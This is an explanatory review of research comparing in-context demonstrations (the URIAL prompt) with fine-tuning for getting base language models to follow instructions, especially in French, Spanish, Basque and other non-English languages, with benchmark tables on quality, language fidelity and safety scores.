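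Most formal letters begin the same way, so it is easy to find a stock opening for the letter to a Ukrainian landlord. A developer could put "Шановний" ("Dear", to a man) after the English request and let the base model continue. This would take almost no effort to try on a current base model. The developer should compare it with the same request under a heading such as "Letter in Ukrainian:", since a template alone accounted for much of the improvement in several of the translation tests. A native speaker would also need to read the letters to the end, because a model that starts in good Ukrainian may still switch to English or stray from the letter's purpose.

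## Putting worked examples in the prompt

A developer who has no second model to supply opening words can instead put a few demonstrations in the prompt, each an instruction with its response, followed by the user's request. The most likely continuation is then another answer, as with the list of translated sentences described earlier. With three demonstrations, base models answer French, Spanish and Basque requests in the right language almost as consistently as tuned models do. The demonstrations close only about 60% of the gap in answer quality between a base model given a bare instruction and a tuned model.

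### The URIAL prompt

The best-known prompt of this kind is URIAL ("untuned LLMs with restyled in-context alignment"), which Lin and colleagues introduced alongside their token-by-token comparison of base and tuned models. That comparison suggested that fine-tuning mostly changes the style of an answer, so they wrote a prompt that shows the base model the style. It has two parts:

- A short set of rules, which they took from Llama 2's chat version. The rules introduce a list of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and ask for answers that are helpful, honest, safe, well structured and engaging.
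- Three demonstrations. In the first, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole some money, and the answer declines, sympathises and suggests going to the authorities. The second is about how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights. The third asks for common types of renewable energy.

Both helpful answers open with a greeting, address the question, give a numbered list of topics with details, and close with a short summary and an offer of more help. The whole prompt is 671 words (1,011 tokens) long and, unlike PRETTY's prefixes, stays the same for every request. A program has to cut the output where the base model starts generating a made-up next query.

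Lin and colleagues tested the prompt on 1,000 English requests, 200 of them harmful. Model judges scored the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety. The table gives the averages.

| | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, instruction only | 2.90 | not reported | 3.33 |
| Base model with URIAL | 4.33 | 4.63 | 4.74 |
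| Tuned version | 4.47 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

The style of the demonstrations mattered a lot. Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18 when the demonstrations had plain, brief answers. It scored 3.72 when a program searched a collection of 800,000 pairs for requests similar to each new query. Human raters compared URIAL with the tuned versions of the two stronger models on 100 requests. They called more than 70% of the comparisons a tie and preferred URIAL about twice as often as the tuned model in the rest.

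In 2023, it seemed that a thousand-token prompt could replace fine-tuning, at least for English speakers using a strong base model. Lin and colleagues expected that coding, mathematics and agents would still need tuned models.

### A less favourable test

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more base models and a different benchmark, MT-Bench, which has 80 English questions in eight categories. Each question has a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores both answers out of 10.

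| | URIAL, first answer | Tuned, first answer | URIAL, second answer | Tuned, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned model only on the first answers of Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. On newer models it fell well behind. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 6.13 over both answers with URIAL, against 8.00 for its tuned version. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the best demonstrations differ between base models, which would favour the models URIAL's designers had worked with. But the tuned versions had also improved a lot between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, so URIAL was being compared with stronger models.

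The gap between the prompted base model and the tuned model depended on the task. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was small in the humanities (9.00 against 9.80) and the sciences (8.00 against 8.60), where an answer is mostly an explanation in a familiar format. The tuned model scored twice as high in mathematics (6.50 against 3.25) and much higher at extracting information from a text (8.78 against 5.95).

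### Decoding settings

Part of URIAL's success comes from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, which works much like Hewitt and colleagues' rule against repeated tokens. With such settings and no demonstrations, the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on the first MT-Bench answers, compared to 7.00 with URIAL. Zhao and colleagues found that more random sampling could badly hurt the bare base model, while the tuned model did about equally well under every setting they tried.

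Demonstrations mattered much more on AlpacaEval 2. The same base model won 2.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo when it had no demonstrations and 12.5% when it had three. So the decoding settings explain most of the first-answer score on MT-Bench, but they can't replace demonstrations in general.

The main setting is the temperature, T. If the model gives token w the score z(w), its probability is

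P(w) = exp(z(w) / T) / Σ exp(z(v) / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens v. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top tokens, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding. Many programs combine this with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Marchisio and colleagues give an example of how this can let in a foreign word. The candidates after "the quick brown" are "fox" with a score of 0.75, "dog" with 0.20, "cube" with −0.10, the Chinese word for fox with −0.20 and "after" with −0.30. With p = 0.75 and T = 1, the group includes the Chinese word, which has a 16% chance of being the next token. With T = 0.5, "fox", "dog" and "cube" together pass the threshold, so the Chinese word can't appear.

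Command R, a tuned model, showed a similar effect. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered its average word-level pass rate on monolingual prompts from 97.2% to 86.5%. The rate fell from 96.9% to 74.5% in Japanese and from 95.9% to 74.7% in Chinese. The line-level rate hardly changed (98.8% and 96.8%), so the higher temperature mainly added stray words in the wrong language, not whole lines. In 15 Chinese answers examined closely, English entered at nine points. The number of candidate tokens averaged 3.56 at those points and 1.61 elsewhere, so English appeared where the choice of next token was less certain.

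Beam search follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Going from one continuation to ten raised Command R's word-level rate on cross-lingual prompts from 94.9% to 96.7%, but lowered the line-level rate from 74.1% to 68.4%. The line-level rate may have fallen because an English answer to an English request is the most probable text overall, so a more thorough search finds it more often.

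Greedy decoding with a mild repetition penalty is a sensible starting point for a base model in a new language. The penalty may need adjusting for languages whose words the tokenizer splits into short pieces, because the same pieces recur often and a strong penalty could push the model away from the right one.

### What the model takes from a demonstration

Demonstrations could help by showing the format, good answers, or how an answer relates to its question. Zhao and colleagues separated these possibilities by damaging the demonstrations in different ways. The table gives first-answer MT-Bench scores for the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The six examples are URIAL's three plus three that the researchers selected.

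| Demonstrations in the prompt | Three examples | Six examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 4.48 | 5.10 |
| Answers without questions | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| Each question with the next one's answer | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| Each question with a random answer from the same category | 6.26 | 5.49 |
| Each question with a random answer from another category | 3.73 | 4.36 |
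| Correct pairs | 6.95 | 7.81 |

Answers without questions did nearly as well as URIAL's three question-answer pairs. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' finding that a model can learn a lot from fine-tuning on responses alone. With six examples, however, correct pairs did clearly better than answers alone, so the model also learns something from how the answers match the questions. Mismatched answers did a lot of harm, bringing the score down to 2.13, close to the minimum of 1.

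This differs from earlier results on classification, where random labels in the demonstrations had little effect. A fluent answer that no longer fits its question may be worse than no demonstration, so developers who translate demonstrations have a reason to ask a speaker of the language to read each question together with its answer.

### More examples, and the same examples as training data

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of examples in the prompt, drawing them at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 detailed English examples written by GPT-4 Turbo. First-answer scores rose up to about 20 examples and then levelled off, and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse with more than 100. On AlpacaEval 2, its win rate was 3.0% with no examples, 11.6% with three, 15.1% with ten and 15.5% with fifty. In translation and summarisation, by contrast, other researchers have found that large numbers of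 examples clearly help.

Choosing the examples worked better than adding more at random. The researchers tried each of 100 SkillMix pairs as a fourth example and kept the best, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61. A fifth and sixth example raised it to 7.81. Because they chose the examples by their effect on MT-Bench, these scores probably overstate the improvement. On AlpacaEval 2, the same six-example prompt raised the win rate only from 7.3% to 8.2%.

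They also fine-tuned the models on the same pairs, which is a fairer way to compare prompting with training than using a company's finished chat model. On first answers, Mistral 7B did about equally well either way with up to 50 examples. Beyond that, only the fine-tuned model kept improving. With 3 to 30 examples, Llama 3.1 8B did better with prompting than with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning caught up with the best prompts only at 2,000 to 4,000 examples.

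This result is encouraging for languages with hardly any instruction data. A developer with thirty good answers in Chichewa may get more from putting them in a prompt than from training on them, provided the base model knows Chichewa well enough. But the experiment was in English, and the advantage of prompting disappeared on follow-up questions.

### Results in French, Spanish and Basque

Ponce and Etchegoyhen provide the main evidence on URIAL in languages other than English. They compared a base model given only the instruction and a field for the answer, the same model with URIAL, and its official tuned version. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and EuroLLM 9B in English, French and Spanish, and Latxa 3.1 8B in Basque.

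The French and Spanish tests used machine translations of Lin and colleagues' 1,000 test requests and the URIAL prompt, corrected by native speakers. GPT-4 rated the responses on the same 1-to-5 scale, with an added score for answering in the user's language. All models used greedy decoding, with a repetition penalty of 1.1 for the base models. The table gives the average of the five quality scores, excluding safety and language.

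| | Instruction only | URIAL | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish | 3.25 | 3.79 | 4.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, French | 3.10 | 3.75 | 4.45 |
| EuroLLM 9B, English | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 |
| EuroLLM 9B, Spanish | 3.13 | 4.09 | 4.46 |
| EuroLLM 9B, French | 3.06 | 4.12 | 4.43 |
| Latxa 3.1 8B, Basque | 2.98 | 3.99 | 4.57 |

URIAL was better than a bare instruction in every row and worse than the tuned model in every row. The researchers conclude that prompting falls further behind fine-tuning outside English, but their numbers support this less strongly than their text does. The text gives URIAL's English average over both models as 4.27, which is EuroLLM's score alone. The true average is 4.06. (Another of their tables gives EuroLLM 4.09 in English, but that row repeats the Spanish quality scores.)

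With the right average, URIAL trails the tuned models by 0.4 points in English and 0.5 in French and Spanish. This widening comes entirely from EuroLLM, and about half of it arises because the tuned EuroLLM did better in French and Spanish than in English. For Llama, the gap is slightly smaller in Spanish (0.68) and French (0.70) than in English (0.77). Prompting with the instruction alone works clearly worse outside English, so demonstrations help more there, adding about 0.8 points in French and Spanish compared with 0.4 in English.

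French and Spanish have plenty of training data. Each makes up 6% of EuroLLM's, compared with 50% for English. Basque is a harder case, but Latxa had extra training in Basque, so its result doesn't show how well URIAL would work for a model trained on little Basque.

### What improves most

The individual scores differ more than the averages suggest. The next table averages both models' scores in French and Spanish. Its last two columns, calculated from the published scores, show how much of the gap URIAL closed between a bare instruction and the tuned model.

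| | Instruction only | URIAL | Tuned | Gap closed, French and Spanish | Gap closed, Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right language | 4.39 | 4.87 | 4.94 | 87% | 88% |
| Engagement | 2.64 | 3.90 | 4.08 | 88% | 87% |
| Clarity | 3.79 | 4.46 | 4.85 | 63% | 54% |
| Helpfulness | 3.30 | 4.08 | 4.68 | 57% | 59% |
| Factual accuracy | 3.40 | 3.88 | 4.34 | 51% | 57% |
| Depth | 2.56 | 3.38 | 4.32 | 47% | 58% |

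Three demonstrations in the prompt nearly restore the language and friendly tone, which are visible in any example, but they improve accuracy and depth only about half as much as fine-tuning does. The superficial alignment hypothesis roughly predicts the result for language and tone. Under that hypothesis, though, accuracy and depth should also come from pretraining, so either the demonstrations don't bring out all that the model knows or fine-tuning adds something more.

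Length may explain some of the difference in depth, since judges tend to find more depth in longer answers. In Lin and colleagues' English test, Llama 2 7B averaged 200 words per answer with URIAL, while its chat version averaged 247.

A language score of 4.87 is hard to interpret because it isn't a pass rate. If the judge gave only 5s for the right language and 1s for the wrong one, the three averages would mean that about 15% of answers failed with a bare instruction, 3% with URIAL and 1.4% after tuning. Answers that mix languages would get scores in between, so the real failure rates are probably somewhat higher. In French, URIAL scored slightly higher than the tuned EuroLLM (4.92 against 4.88).

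In Basque, URIAL's language score of 4.89 doesn't differ significantly from the tuned model's 4.93, but the tuned model is significantly ahead on all five quality scores.

### Endless answers and unrelated code

Ponce and Etchegoyhen's counts of endless output and unrelated code show how far demonstrations prevent these failures. The table adds the two rates together.

| | Instruction only | URIAL | Tuned |
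|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish | 4.10% | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, French | 4.48% | 1.60% | 0.60% |
| EuroLLM 9B, Spanish | 15.20% | 1.70% | 0.90% |
| EuroLLM 9B, French | 19.10% | 2.40% | 0.60% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, English | 23.75% | 13.60% | 0.50% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B, English | 37.00% | 5.60% | 2.60% |

Demonstrations almost eliminated the unrelated code. In French, for example, EuroLLM 9B's rate fell from 14.10% to zero. The model had apparently continued bare instructions as if they were the start of a technical document, and three ordinary conversations in the prompt corrected this.

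The worked examples did less to reduce endless output, which accounts for all of URIAL's remaining failures in French and Spanish. In the smallest Llama model, the rate of endless output rose from 4.75% to 13.40%. At EuroLLM's French rate of 2.40%, a service that handles 1,000 requests a day would produce 24 unusable answers a day. A length limit would cut these answers short but wouldn't make them good.

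### Refusing harmful requests

A base model with a bare instruction mostly does what a harmful request asks. Its average safety score in English was about 2.0 out of 5. URIAL, with its one example of a refusal, raised the average to about 4.88, close to the tuned models' 4.96. (The paper's text gives 4.98 for URIAL, which again is EuroLLM's score alone.)

This didn't carry over reliably to other languages. With URIAL, Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.88 in French, slightly above its tuned version, but only 3.69 in Spanish. The Spanish score was 1.24 below the tuned version's and 1.10 below the base model's own score with URIAL in English. In Basque, Latxa scored 4.39 with URIAL, compared with 3.13 when given only the instruction and 4.56 after tuning.

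Ponce and Etchegoyhen don't explain the Spanish result, but it shows that a translated prompt can work well for ordinary requests and still fail at refusals. Developers therefore have to test each language separately. Adding another refusal example might help. In Lin and colleagues' English tests, a longer prompt of eight examples, including one more on safety, raised Llama 2 7B's safety score from 4.29 to 4.97, though its answers to ordinary requests got slightly worse.

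### Small models

Response quality depends more on model size with prompting than with fine-tuning. Ponce and Etchegoyhen found that in English, going from 8 or 9 billion parameters to under 2 billion lowered average quality across the two model families from 4.06 to 2.83 with URIAL, and from 4.45 to 3.74 after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning improved Llama 3.2 1B much more than EuroLLM 1.7B. Llama scored 2.70 with URIAL and 4.20 after tuning, while EuroLLM scored 2.96 and 3.28. Neither small model is useful with URIAL alone, so someone who needs a model that runs on a phone, in any language, should expect to fine-tune it.

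### Demonstrations in other languages

The French, Spanish and Basque tests used demonstrations in the target language. With the base version of Command R, Marchisio and colleagues used only demonstrations in other languages, to show the model the task without also showing it which language to write. They chose five English questions with answers and machine-translated them. For cross-lingual prompts, a demonstration might be an English question that asks for a reply in French, followed by a French answer, and the actual request might then ask for a reply in Arabic.

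| Command R base model | Monolingual prompts | Cross-lingual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 86.2% | 1.1% |
| Question-and-answer layout | 85.3% | 20.9% |
| One demonstration | 94.1% | 90.7% |
| Five demonstrations | 99.0% | 95.0% |

With five demonstrations, the base model had a higher line-level pass rate on cross-lingual prompts than the finished Command R (68.1%) or the versions that the researchers fine-tuned on English or multilingual data (about 78%). It also used fewer stray English words. The demonstrations also helped in languages where the layout alone had achieved very little. The cross-lingual pass rate rose from 3.3% to 91.0% in Arabic and from 5.3% to 96.0% in Hindi.

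So a model can learn from examples to follow the instruction "reply in Arabic" even when the examples contain no Arabic. But the pass rates don't measure whether the Arabic answers were good.

Adding a single demonstration can lower the pass rate. On monolingual French prompts, it fell from 86.3% with the layout alone to 47.5% with one demonstration, then rose to 98.3% with five. The paper doesn't explain this, but the model may have copied the language of its only example. Five examples in several languages would make it clearer that the answer should be in the same language as the question.

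Tuned models can be even more sensitive to demonstrations. One demonstration in another language lowered the tuned Command R's score from 98.6% to 68.3% on monolingual prompts, and from 99.5% to 5.5% in English. The same demonstration format raised its score on cross-lingual prompts to 82.9%. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, URIAL also lowered the tuned Mistral 7B's MT-Bench average from 7.55 to 7.21. Developers who switch from a base model to a tuned one may therefore get better results by removing the demonstrations.

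### Choosing and paying for the demonstrations

None of these experiments compares target-language demonstrations with English ones on the same base model, so we don't know which work better. When users write in the target language, demonstrations in that language have an obvious advantage, because the whole prompt is then in one language. They also give the model good Basque or Ukrainian to imitate. Using the English URIAL prompt with a Basque question would put a thousand tokens of English before the question.

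When the request is in English and the answer isn't, the demonstrations should also pair English requests with answers in the target language. For the letter to a Ukrainian landlord, a developer could write three English requests for different kinds of text in Ukrainian and have a native speaker write the responses. At least one could be a letter, since the style of the answers matters so much. If the same prompt has to serve several languages, it's better to mix languages in the demonstrations, as Marchisio and colleagues did.

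Three demonstrations take little work to write, but they make every request longer. URIAL's prompt is 1,011 tokens long in English, and a translation may need far more. At twice the length, it would fill about half of Llama 2's 4,096-token limit but less than 2% of the 128,000 tokens that Llama 3.1 accepts. About 50 SkillMix examples fit into 32,000 tokens, so a larger set of 20 would take up about 13,000.

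Lin and colleagues point out that if the prompt is fixed, a program can process the demonstrations once and store the network's intermediate results for later requests. This saves most of the repeated work. But the stored results take up memory, and the model still has to read them for every token it generates. With enough traffic, fine-tuning may be cheaper, regardless of its effect on quality.

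### Conversations

Most users ask follow-up questions, and URIAL is worst at those. Lin and colleagues show that it can hold a conversation if the program adds the earlier exchanges to the prompt. In their example, Llama 2 7B gives a recipe for a Bloody Mary, suggests variations and then proposes names for the drink. But it says "Hello!" before each list, as the demonstrations do, and seven of its ten names are "The Bloody Mary", with or without another word such as "Deluxe".

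Zhao and colleagues found that adding more single-question demonstrations made the model's answers to a second question worse, eventually worse than with no demonstrations. The model seems to copy the pattern of one question and one complete answer. Fine-tuning on the same single-question examples improved answers to the second question.

Demonstrations that contain a follow-up question partly solve the problem. These are the second-answer scores on MT-Bench:

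| Prompt or model | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no demonstrations | 5.17 | 5.68 |
| URIAL | 5.31 | 5.55 |
| URIAL with a follow-up added to each example | 6.44 | 5.68 |
| URIAL plus three two-question examples | 6.71 | 6.31 |
| Tuned version | 7.73 | 7.21 |

The fourth row uses a line of text to separate the single-question examples from the two-question ones. Six two-question examples did no better than three. These tests are all in English, and Marchisio and colleagues' benchmark covers only single requests. A developer would therefore need to check whether a base model stays in Ukrainian through a long conversation. The model's earlier answers should help, since they add Ukrainian to the prompt, but any slip into English would also stay in the prompt and make further slips more likely.

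### Does preference training explain the rest of the gap?

In French and Spanish, URIAL trails the tuned Llama 3.1 by about 0.7 points and the tuned EuroLLM by 0.3 to 0.4. The tuned Llama has had preference training as well as SFT, while the tuned EuroLLM has had only SFT. Preference training could explain the larger gap with Llama, but so could Meta's other data and methods.

Ponce and Etchegoyhen tested the idea more directly on the two small models. They trained the base models on about 64,000 English comparisons using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Quality with URIAL rose from 2.70 to 2.88 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 2.96 to 3.12 for EuroLLM 1.7B, but both remained below their tuned versions, which scored 4.20 and 3.28. Llama's safety score with URIAL fell from 3.51 to 1.89. One round of DPO on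 a very small model is weak evidence about what Meta's full training did for an 8B model, but the results don't suggest that preference training can replace SFT.

In the English experiments with SkillMix, the best prompts for Llama 3.1 8B did about as well on first answers as SFT on 2,000 to 4,000 examples. The remaining gap between both methods and Meta's instruction-tuned version must come from something those examples lack, which could be preference training, more data or better data. On second answers, SFT alone was clearly better than prompting.

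Preference training may therefore explain part of the gap for Llama, but it can't explain the gap for EuroLLM, whose tuned version had none. In French and Spanish, EuroLLM's answers had more depth with SFT (4.27) than with URIAL (3.59), and fewer were unusable.

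## Fine-tuning on English alone, or with a few other languages

If prompting doesn't produce good enough answers, a developer has to train the model, but not necessarily in the target language. English instruction data is plentiful, and what a model learns from it can carry over to other languages. After English-only SFT, Llama 2 13B answered most French, Portuguese and Russian requests in the right language and fairly helpfully, though with more factual errors than in English. But English-only SFT can also produce a model that often answers in English whatever language the user writes in. Mixing in a small number of examples from other languages makes this much less likely.

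### What English examples leave undecided

If every request and answer in the training data is in English, a model could learn either to answer in the user's language or to always answer in English. Both rules fit the data equally well, so the training loss doesn't favor either. The rule the model follows when a user writes in Ukrainian probably depends on what it learned in pretraining and how much fine-tuning has changed that. Tests in English don't reveal which rule it learned, because both produce English answers.

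A Spanish example breaks the tie, because a model that always answers in English would give the Spanish response a low probability. The example is also evidence against answering Ukrainian users in English, since that would follow from the same rule. If this account is right, a few examples in other languages should make a large difference, even for languages missing from the training data.

### Llama 2 after English-only training

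Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, tested English-only SFT in unusual detail. For their main model, they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2 13B on Dolly, a crowdsourced set of 15,000 English examples. For comparison, they trained the same base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples. The test had 113 requests, spread evenly over 25 kinds of task such as writing an email or suggesting a recipe. Fluent speakers corrected machine translations of the requests into French, Portuguese and Russian. They also rated the answers to 30 requests in each language from 0 to 2 on six criteria.

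| Human ratings | Dolly, English | Dolly, other languages | LIMA, English | LIMA, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.77 | 1.35 | 1.60 | 0.94 |
| Correct language | 2.00 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 1.27 |
| Fluency | 2.00 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.25 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.80 | 1.46 | 1.83 | 1.16 |
| Logical coherence | 2.00 | 1.86 | 1.93 | 1.47 |
| Harmlessness | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.98 |

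For language, 0 means the wrong language, 1 means the right language with occasional switches, and 2 means no problem. A score of 1.87 therefore means between 6.5% and 13% of the answers had a language problem. Answers in the wrong language don't count towards the other five scores, so the helpfulness score of 1.35 applies only to answers in the language the user wrote in.

Much of the gap in helpfulness came from factual errors. The model could explain the rules of sports popular in the United States when asked in English, but often made them up in the other languages. It also made more mistakes in calculations and had trouble finding rhymes or rewriting sentences, though it could list synonyms. Some answers were correct but useless. For example, when asked in Russian how to install a window blind, it recommended following the instructions that came with the blind.

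The model met extra conditions in a request, such as a length limit or a scientific style, about as often in Russian (65% on average) as in English (62%). There were exceptions, such as formatting the answer as a web page, which it did 57% of the time in English but only 14% in Russian.

Chirkova and Nikoulina then changed one part of the method at a time. These are the human ratings for French, Portuguese and Russian together:

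| Base model and training | Helpfulness | Correct language | Fluency | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, English Dolly | 1.35 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.46 |
| The same with LoRA | 1.14 | 1.87 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| Llama 2 13B, Dolly in four languages | 1.09 | 1.96 | 1.82 | 1.24 |
| Llama 2 7B, English Dolly | 1.19 | 1.71 | 1.88 | 1.42 |
| Tower 7B, English Dolly | 1.24 | 1.89 | 1.94 | 1.31 |

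Tower is Llama 2 7B with further training on text in ten languages. It kept to the user's language better than Llama 2 7B did, but was no more accurate. For the third row, the researchers machine-translated Dolly into the three test languages and trained on all four versions. The model then almost always used the right language, but its answers were less helpful. Translation errors may explain this. The model also saw less of the original English data, because the run was no longer than the others and drew equally on the four languages. Each row is based on only 90 answers, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

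### The learning rate and the size of the dataset

The learning rate, η, controls how far each training step moves the weights. In the simplest version, a weight w changes by

w ← w − η · g

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Chirkova and Nikoulina tried rates of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. At the lowest rate, the model hadn't learned enough, and in some languages its answers were often irrelevant. At the highest, it had learned too much English. It answered in the wrong language more often, mixed languages and wrote more words that failed a spelling check. The middle rate worked best for full fine-tuning, and the highest for LoRA.

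A developer who looked only at English answers could easily choose too high a rate. The researchers chose theirs by checking answers in all four languages with three automatic tools: a language identifier, a spelling checker, and a tuned Llama 2 model that judged whether each answer was relevant. English-only SFT therefore requires some test requests in the target language, but no training data or reference answers.

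The model trained on LIMA did poorly in languages other than English at every learning rate tried. Its English scores are close to those of the Dolly model, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that 1,000 examples can be enough. In the other languages it scored 1.27, which reflects language problems in 37% to 73% of its answers. Training on a reduced version of Dolly gave similar results, so the number of examples seems to matter more than their content.

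But the model also went through the small dataset many more times, because every run lasted 1,000 steps. With each pass, training rewards English output again, while the model has less left to learn about answering requests. The researchers used the final version of the model from each run, so the experiment doesn't rule out that an earlier version of the LIMA model would have answered in French more often.

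The GPT-3.5 judge's scores alone would have partly hidden this failure. GPT-3.5 rated the LIMA model's helpfulness outside English at 1.52, while human raters gave it 0.94. Chirkova and Nikoulina attribute the gap to the judge scoring long answers higher, since models learn to write long answers from LIMA.

### How few examples in other languages are enough

Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, found that including about 40 examples in other languages helps a model follow instructions in those languages. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages, using 4,640 English examples and machine translations of them into 11 languages. In one experiment they replaced 1% of the English examples with translations, three or four for each of the 11 languages. The model's answers in those languages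 improved substantially, and its English answers did not get worse.

They then repeated the experiment with only five of the languages: Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili. Answers also improved in the six languages dropped from the training data, including Czech, Hebrew and Hindi.

Their measure sets a demanding standard. For each language, a model judge compared the answers with those of a model trained on all 4,640 examples in that language. It saw each pair of answers twice, in both orders, and a tie meant that it had changed its mind. The score over n requests is

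score = 100 · (wins + ½ · ties) / n

so 50 means that the two models did equally well. Training on any single language helped with the others. Even the Hindi-trained model, which had the lowest average, scored over 30 in nine of the 11 other languages. When the researchers divided the same number of examples among three or four languages, the average score in languages outside the training data rose to almost 50, and further languages added nothing.

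So a model trained on no Hebrew examples could do about as well in Hebrew as one trained on thousands. However, those examples were machine translations, and a model trained on examples that people wrote in Hebrew might have been harder to match.

It's hard to predict which languages will help most. In a separate test with seven Slavic languages, it made no clear difference whether two languages shared an alphabet or whether their speakers could understand each other. A language's share of the pretraining data correlated only weakly (0.22) with how well training in it carried over.

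*Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* reports a similar experiment on Llama 2 7B. The researchers started with 3,200 English conversations and replaced 200 at a time with conversations in Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French, in that order. GPT-3.5 rated the answers to 300 requests, and any answer in the wrong language got the lowest possible rating. Adding Spanish greatly improved the ratings in most other languages. Ratings levelled off once Russian was added too, and it made little difference whether a language was itself in the training data. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, one additional language was necessary and mostly sufficient.

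The researchers got about the same results when they replaced the Spanish or Russian conversations with translations of the original English ones, which suggests that the gains didn't come simply from new topics. They also found that adding languages helped more than adding examples in the same language. The exceptions were Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which Llama 2 had hardly seen in pretraining. Answers in these languages looked enough like the right language to pass the language identifier, but most were nonsense.

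A larger dataset still needs a variety of languages. *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023) compared 52,000 English examples from Alpaca with a mixture of the same size, made up of English and machine translations into eight other languages. Training on either took the same amount of compute. Models trained only on English did reasonably well in Spanish and French but very badly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese, while those trained on the mixture did well in all five. Training on all the translated data took nine times as much compute and gave only slightly better results. In Bengali and Norwegian, which weren't in the training data, the results were worse than with the small mixture.

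### Why the studies disagree about wrong-language answers

The experiments with training data in only one language gave very different results:

| Experiment | Base model | Training examples | Wrong-language answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chirkova and Nikoulina, Dolly | Llama 2 13B | 15,000 | Rare |
| Chirkova and Nikoulina, LIMA | Llama 2 13B | 1,000 | Common |
| *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* | Llama 2 7B | 3,200 | Common |
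| Chen and colleagues | Llama, BLOOM and others | 52,000 | Common |
| Shaham and colleagues | PaLM 2-S | 4,640 | 1 in 240 |

Shaham and colleagues fine-tuned a model on each of 12 languages, asked it questions in another language, and checked the language of 240 answers by hand. They suggest that PaLM 2 stays in the user's language because it was pretrained on so many languages. Chirkova and Nikoulina reply that Llama 2 can do so too, given enough instruction data and the right learning rate, although only about 2% of its pretraining data is in languages other than English.

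Both could be correct if multilingual pretraining makes a model more tolerant of heavy training in one language. The Llama 2 7B model in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* trained for 2,000 steps on 64 sequences each. That is at least 40 passes through 3,200 conversations. The learning rate was probably not too high, since it was a tenth of the one that Chirkova and Nikoulina chose for LoRA, so repetition is a more likely cause of the wrong-language answers. PaLM 2-S trained for 2,000 steps on 128 examples each, or about 55 passes, and still answered in the right language. (The researchers kept the version that scored best on a separate set of examples, which may have come earlier in the run.)

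Chen and colleagues' results are harder to explain, because they had more English data than anyone else. Chirkova and Nikoulina credit their own better result to careful tuning of the learning rate. Another difference is that Chen and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its loss on held-out examples. If those examples were in English, the loss would not show that the model had stopped answering in Russian.

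The scoring was also stricter. Chen and colleagues scored each answer's quality from 1 to 3 but gave a 0 if the language was wrong, even for a good English answer to a Russian question. English-trained models lost far more points this way than the others, so many of their answers were reasonable but in the wrong language. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Dolly model had a language score of 1.77 in Russian, which means at most 23% of its answers had a language problem. Rerunning the Alpaca experiment at several learning rates would help settle the question.

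*Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* concludes that two or three training languages are "both necessary and sufficient". The Dolly result is a counterexample to the claim that they are necessary, at least for French, Portuguese and Russian. Still, a few hundred translated examples cost very little and make the outcome depend much less on the right training settings.

### English requests for answers in another language

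In most of these tests, users wrote in the language they wanted the answer in. The request for a letter to a Ukrainian landlord is different because it is in English. Marchisio and colleagues tested both situations after fine-tuning the base version of Command R in several ways. The table shows the share of answers with every line in the right language and, among those answers, the share without stray words.

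| Command R base model | Lines, same language | Lines, English request | Words, same language | Words, English request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 86.2% | 1.1% | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| English SFT | 77.8% | 78.3% | 96.2% | 91.7% |
| English SFT and preference training | 74.3% | 85.7% | 90.9% | 87.4% |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3% | 78.2% | 95.5% | 90.0% |
| Multilingual SFT and preference training | 98.9% | 89.4% | 93.4% | 86.9% |

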